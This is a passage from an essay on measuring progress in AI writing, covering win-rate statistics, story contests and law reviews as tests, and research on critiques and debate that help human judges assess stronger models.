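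The forecast could easily be wrong. It assumes, among other things, that a single quality explains all preferences, that preferences never run in a circle, and that it doesn't matter who is judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists these assumptions and notes that real data often violate them. Readers might choose each new model because its style is fresh after a year of the old one, and a fifth-generation story might then do no better than a first-generation one. Small biases also accumulate. If five successive models are equally good, but readers choose each new one over the last 55% of the time because they favour the newer style, the calculation still predicts that the fifth will beat the first 69% of the time. LLM judges also have circular preferences, which are the subject of *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

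A stored reference eventually becomes too easy to beat. If a model beats the reference 95% of the time, a successor that beats that model 55% of the time should beat the reference about 96% of the time. Distinguishing those two rates would take roughly 9,000 comparisons for each model. The evaluator should add a newer reference well before then and keep the old one for a few direct comparisons.

### Story prizes and law reviews

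People already judge each other's writing in competitions and journals. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes that evaluators use these to test AI, for example by seeing whether an AI could win a short-story contest or publish a law review article. The precedent is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions.

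The proposal gives evaluators experienced judges and a standard not designed for AI. But story contests normally lack the Olympiad's shared problems and detailed marking scheme. On an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, also mentioned the risk of flooding editors' inboxes. The speakers discussed paying reviewers for the extra work.

*Creative Writing and AI* (Park, 2026) describes a contest that the University of California, Santa Barbara held for its students in 2024. Three judges read 41 stories blind: 16 by people, four by AI and 21 by people working with AI. All four AI stories finished in the middle, and a student working with Claude 3 Sonnet won. A student wrote one oddly worded story unaided, but all three judges felt certain that it involved a lot of AI. Most of the entrants had been writing for less than a year, so finishing in the middle is weak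 evidence of how AI compares with professional fiction writers. Four AI stories are also too few to compare one model with another.

The results of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize can't serve as a measurement of AI writing, because the authorship of winning stories is disputed and nobody knows how many AI stories entered and lost. The AI detector Pangram flagged three of the five regional winners as at least partly AI-written, according to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026). The overall winner denied using AI. The foundation that runs the prize reviewed the finalists' drafts and notes, and said it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. The literary magazine Granta decided to stop publishing the winners.

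Even an openly organised entry would be a poor test if only the winners counted. The Free Press (2026) reports that the prize's readers and judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five. A typical story had a 0.06% chance of reaching the last five. If a model's stories were ten times as likely to get there, evaluators would still need to enter about 156 to expect one finalist. With the same advantage at the first cut, about a quarter of the model's stories would reach the last 200, compared with 2.6% of typical entries, so 20 or 30 stories would probably be enough to detect it. The first readers' decisions are therefore much more useful than the final prize, if the organisers agree to share them.

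Acceptance by at least one law review proves little about an article's quality, since *The Coming Law Review Shortage* estimates that authors submit about 5,000 articles a year for roughly 5,600 places. It expects AI to push submissions to around 8,000, which would make acceptance harder to get, but it expects editors to rely more on authors' prestige as well. An evaluator also can't simply submit AI articles under a person's name. Since January 2026, the California Law Review's *AI Author Policy* (2026) has required authors whose articles are accepted to sign an agreement on AI use and disclosure.

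The AI articles that law schools and journals have published so far were openly labelled. Above the Law's *Law Review Puts Out Full Issue Of Articles Written With AI* (2025) covers one such issue. TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk Law, shared an article that Claude Fable 5 had written from one prompt in less than an hour. Readers can judge the article, but Perlman didn't put it through a blind selection.

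Writing contests would work better as a source of readers than as a pass-or-fail test. With the organisers' consent, an evaluator could pay the first-round readers to judge a mixed batch of stories by the old model, the new model and professionals. The readers would know that AI wrote some of the stories, but not which ones, and no AI story would take a person's place in the contest.

### Work that exceeds its judges

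Graders may mark down the better of two legal memos because they can't follow its argument, and lawyers can certainly miss an error. These problems only partly apply to fiction, since readers can't be mistaken about having enjoyed a thriller, but they can still miss a pattern that would have changed their opinion of it.

A model can help evaluators by pointing out possible faults for them to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so critiques may not improve fast enough to keep up with the work they assess.

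Critiques can also miss problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people involved in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, but they suggest that a panel shouldn't rely on critiques alone.

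A critique can make graders agree without making them right. In a small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who saw the same AI critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped everyone see the same faults, or it may have anchored them to the AI's opinion. An evaluator who measured only agreement would count either as an improvement.

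*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on fact-checking, found that showing raters evidence encouraged appropriate trust, while showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. For a legal memo, the assistant could therefore open the cited case at the relevant paragraph and leave the lawyer to decide whether it supports the point.

Debate is a more demanding aid, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, one true and one false. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy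 didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which stronger one-sided advisers made judges less accurate, which is a good reason not to let a new model argue for its own memo.

The improvement is real but leaves people only a little above the 50% they would get by guessing. Groups reached 65.3% when Carro and colleagues used a weighted vote. Discussion was riskier because, in groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Graders should therefore record their verdicts before talking.

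Evidence is mixed on whether debate helps LLM judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested claims about COVID-19, LLM judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

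All of these debates concerned claims that are true or false. Lawyers could use debate for parts of a memo, such as whether an exception applies, though even some of those questions have no agreed answer. It's much less clear what a debate about the unopened desk drawers would achieve. One side might point out that the woman's father never opened letters either, and a reader who had missed this might come to prefer that draft. The reader might be reading better or might only have adopted the debater's taste.

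Evaluators can use the planted pairs to test any of these aids. Readers first give an unaided verdict, then a random half get the aid and everyone judges again. Evaluators should keep the aid only if it helps readers find more planted faults without leading them to reject more sound texts. The test covers only faults that evaluators know how to plant, so it can't guarantee that readers will recognise an improvement nobody anticipated.

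### Next to a capability index

A writing measure would be most useful if reported separately from a capability index like the one METR used to assess Anthropic, because the other scores in the index would outweigh it. A report on a new model might give its index score, then its win rates against last year's model as judged by trained writers, literary readers and lawyers, each with an interval. An interval based on 784 independent comparisons would extend about 3.5 percentage points either way.

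The index and the win rate are in different units, so an evaluator can't subtract one from the other to find out how far writing has fallen behind. But the two lines can still show whether progress sped up at about the same time. If the index rises steeply while the win rate stays within a few points of 50%, the gains in code and maths probably aren't spreading to writing, at least not to the kind these readers were asked about. If the interval around the win rate runs from 45% to 65%, the study was too small to tell whether writing improved.

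Detecting an acceleration in writing progress takes more data than detecting a gain. If one year's model beats its predecessor in 55% of comparisons and the next year's model beats its own predecessor in 60%, the rate of progress has doubled. This is because a 55% win rate corresponds to odds of 1.22, and two such steps multiply to odds of about 1.5, which is a 60% win rate. An evaluator needs about 1,500 independent comparisons in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. With 784 a year, the study would miss it about half the time.
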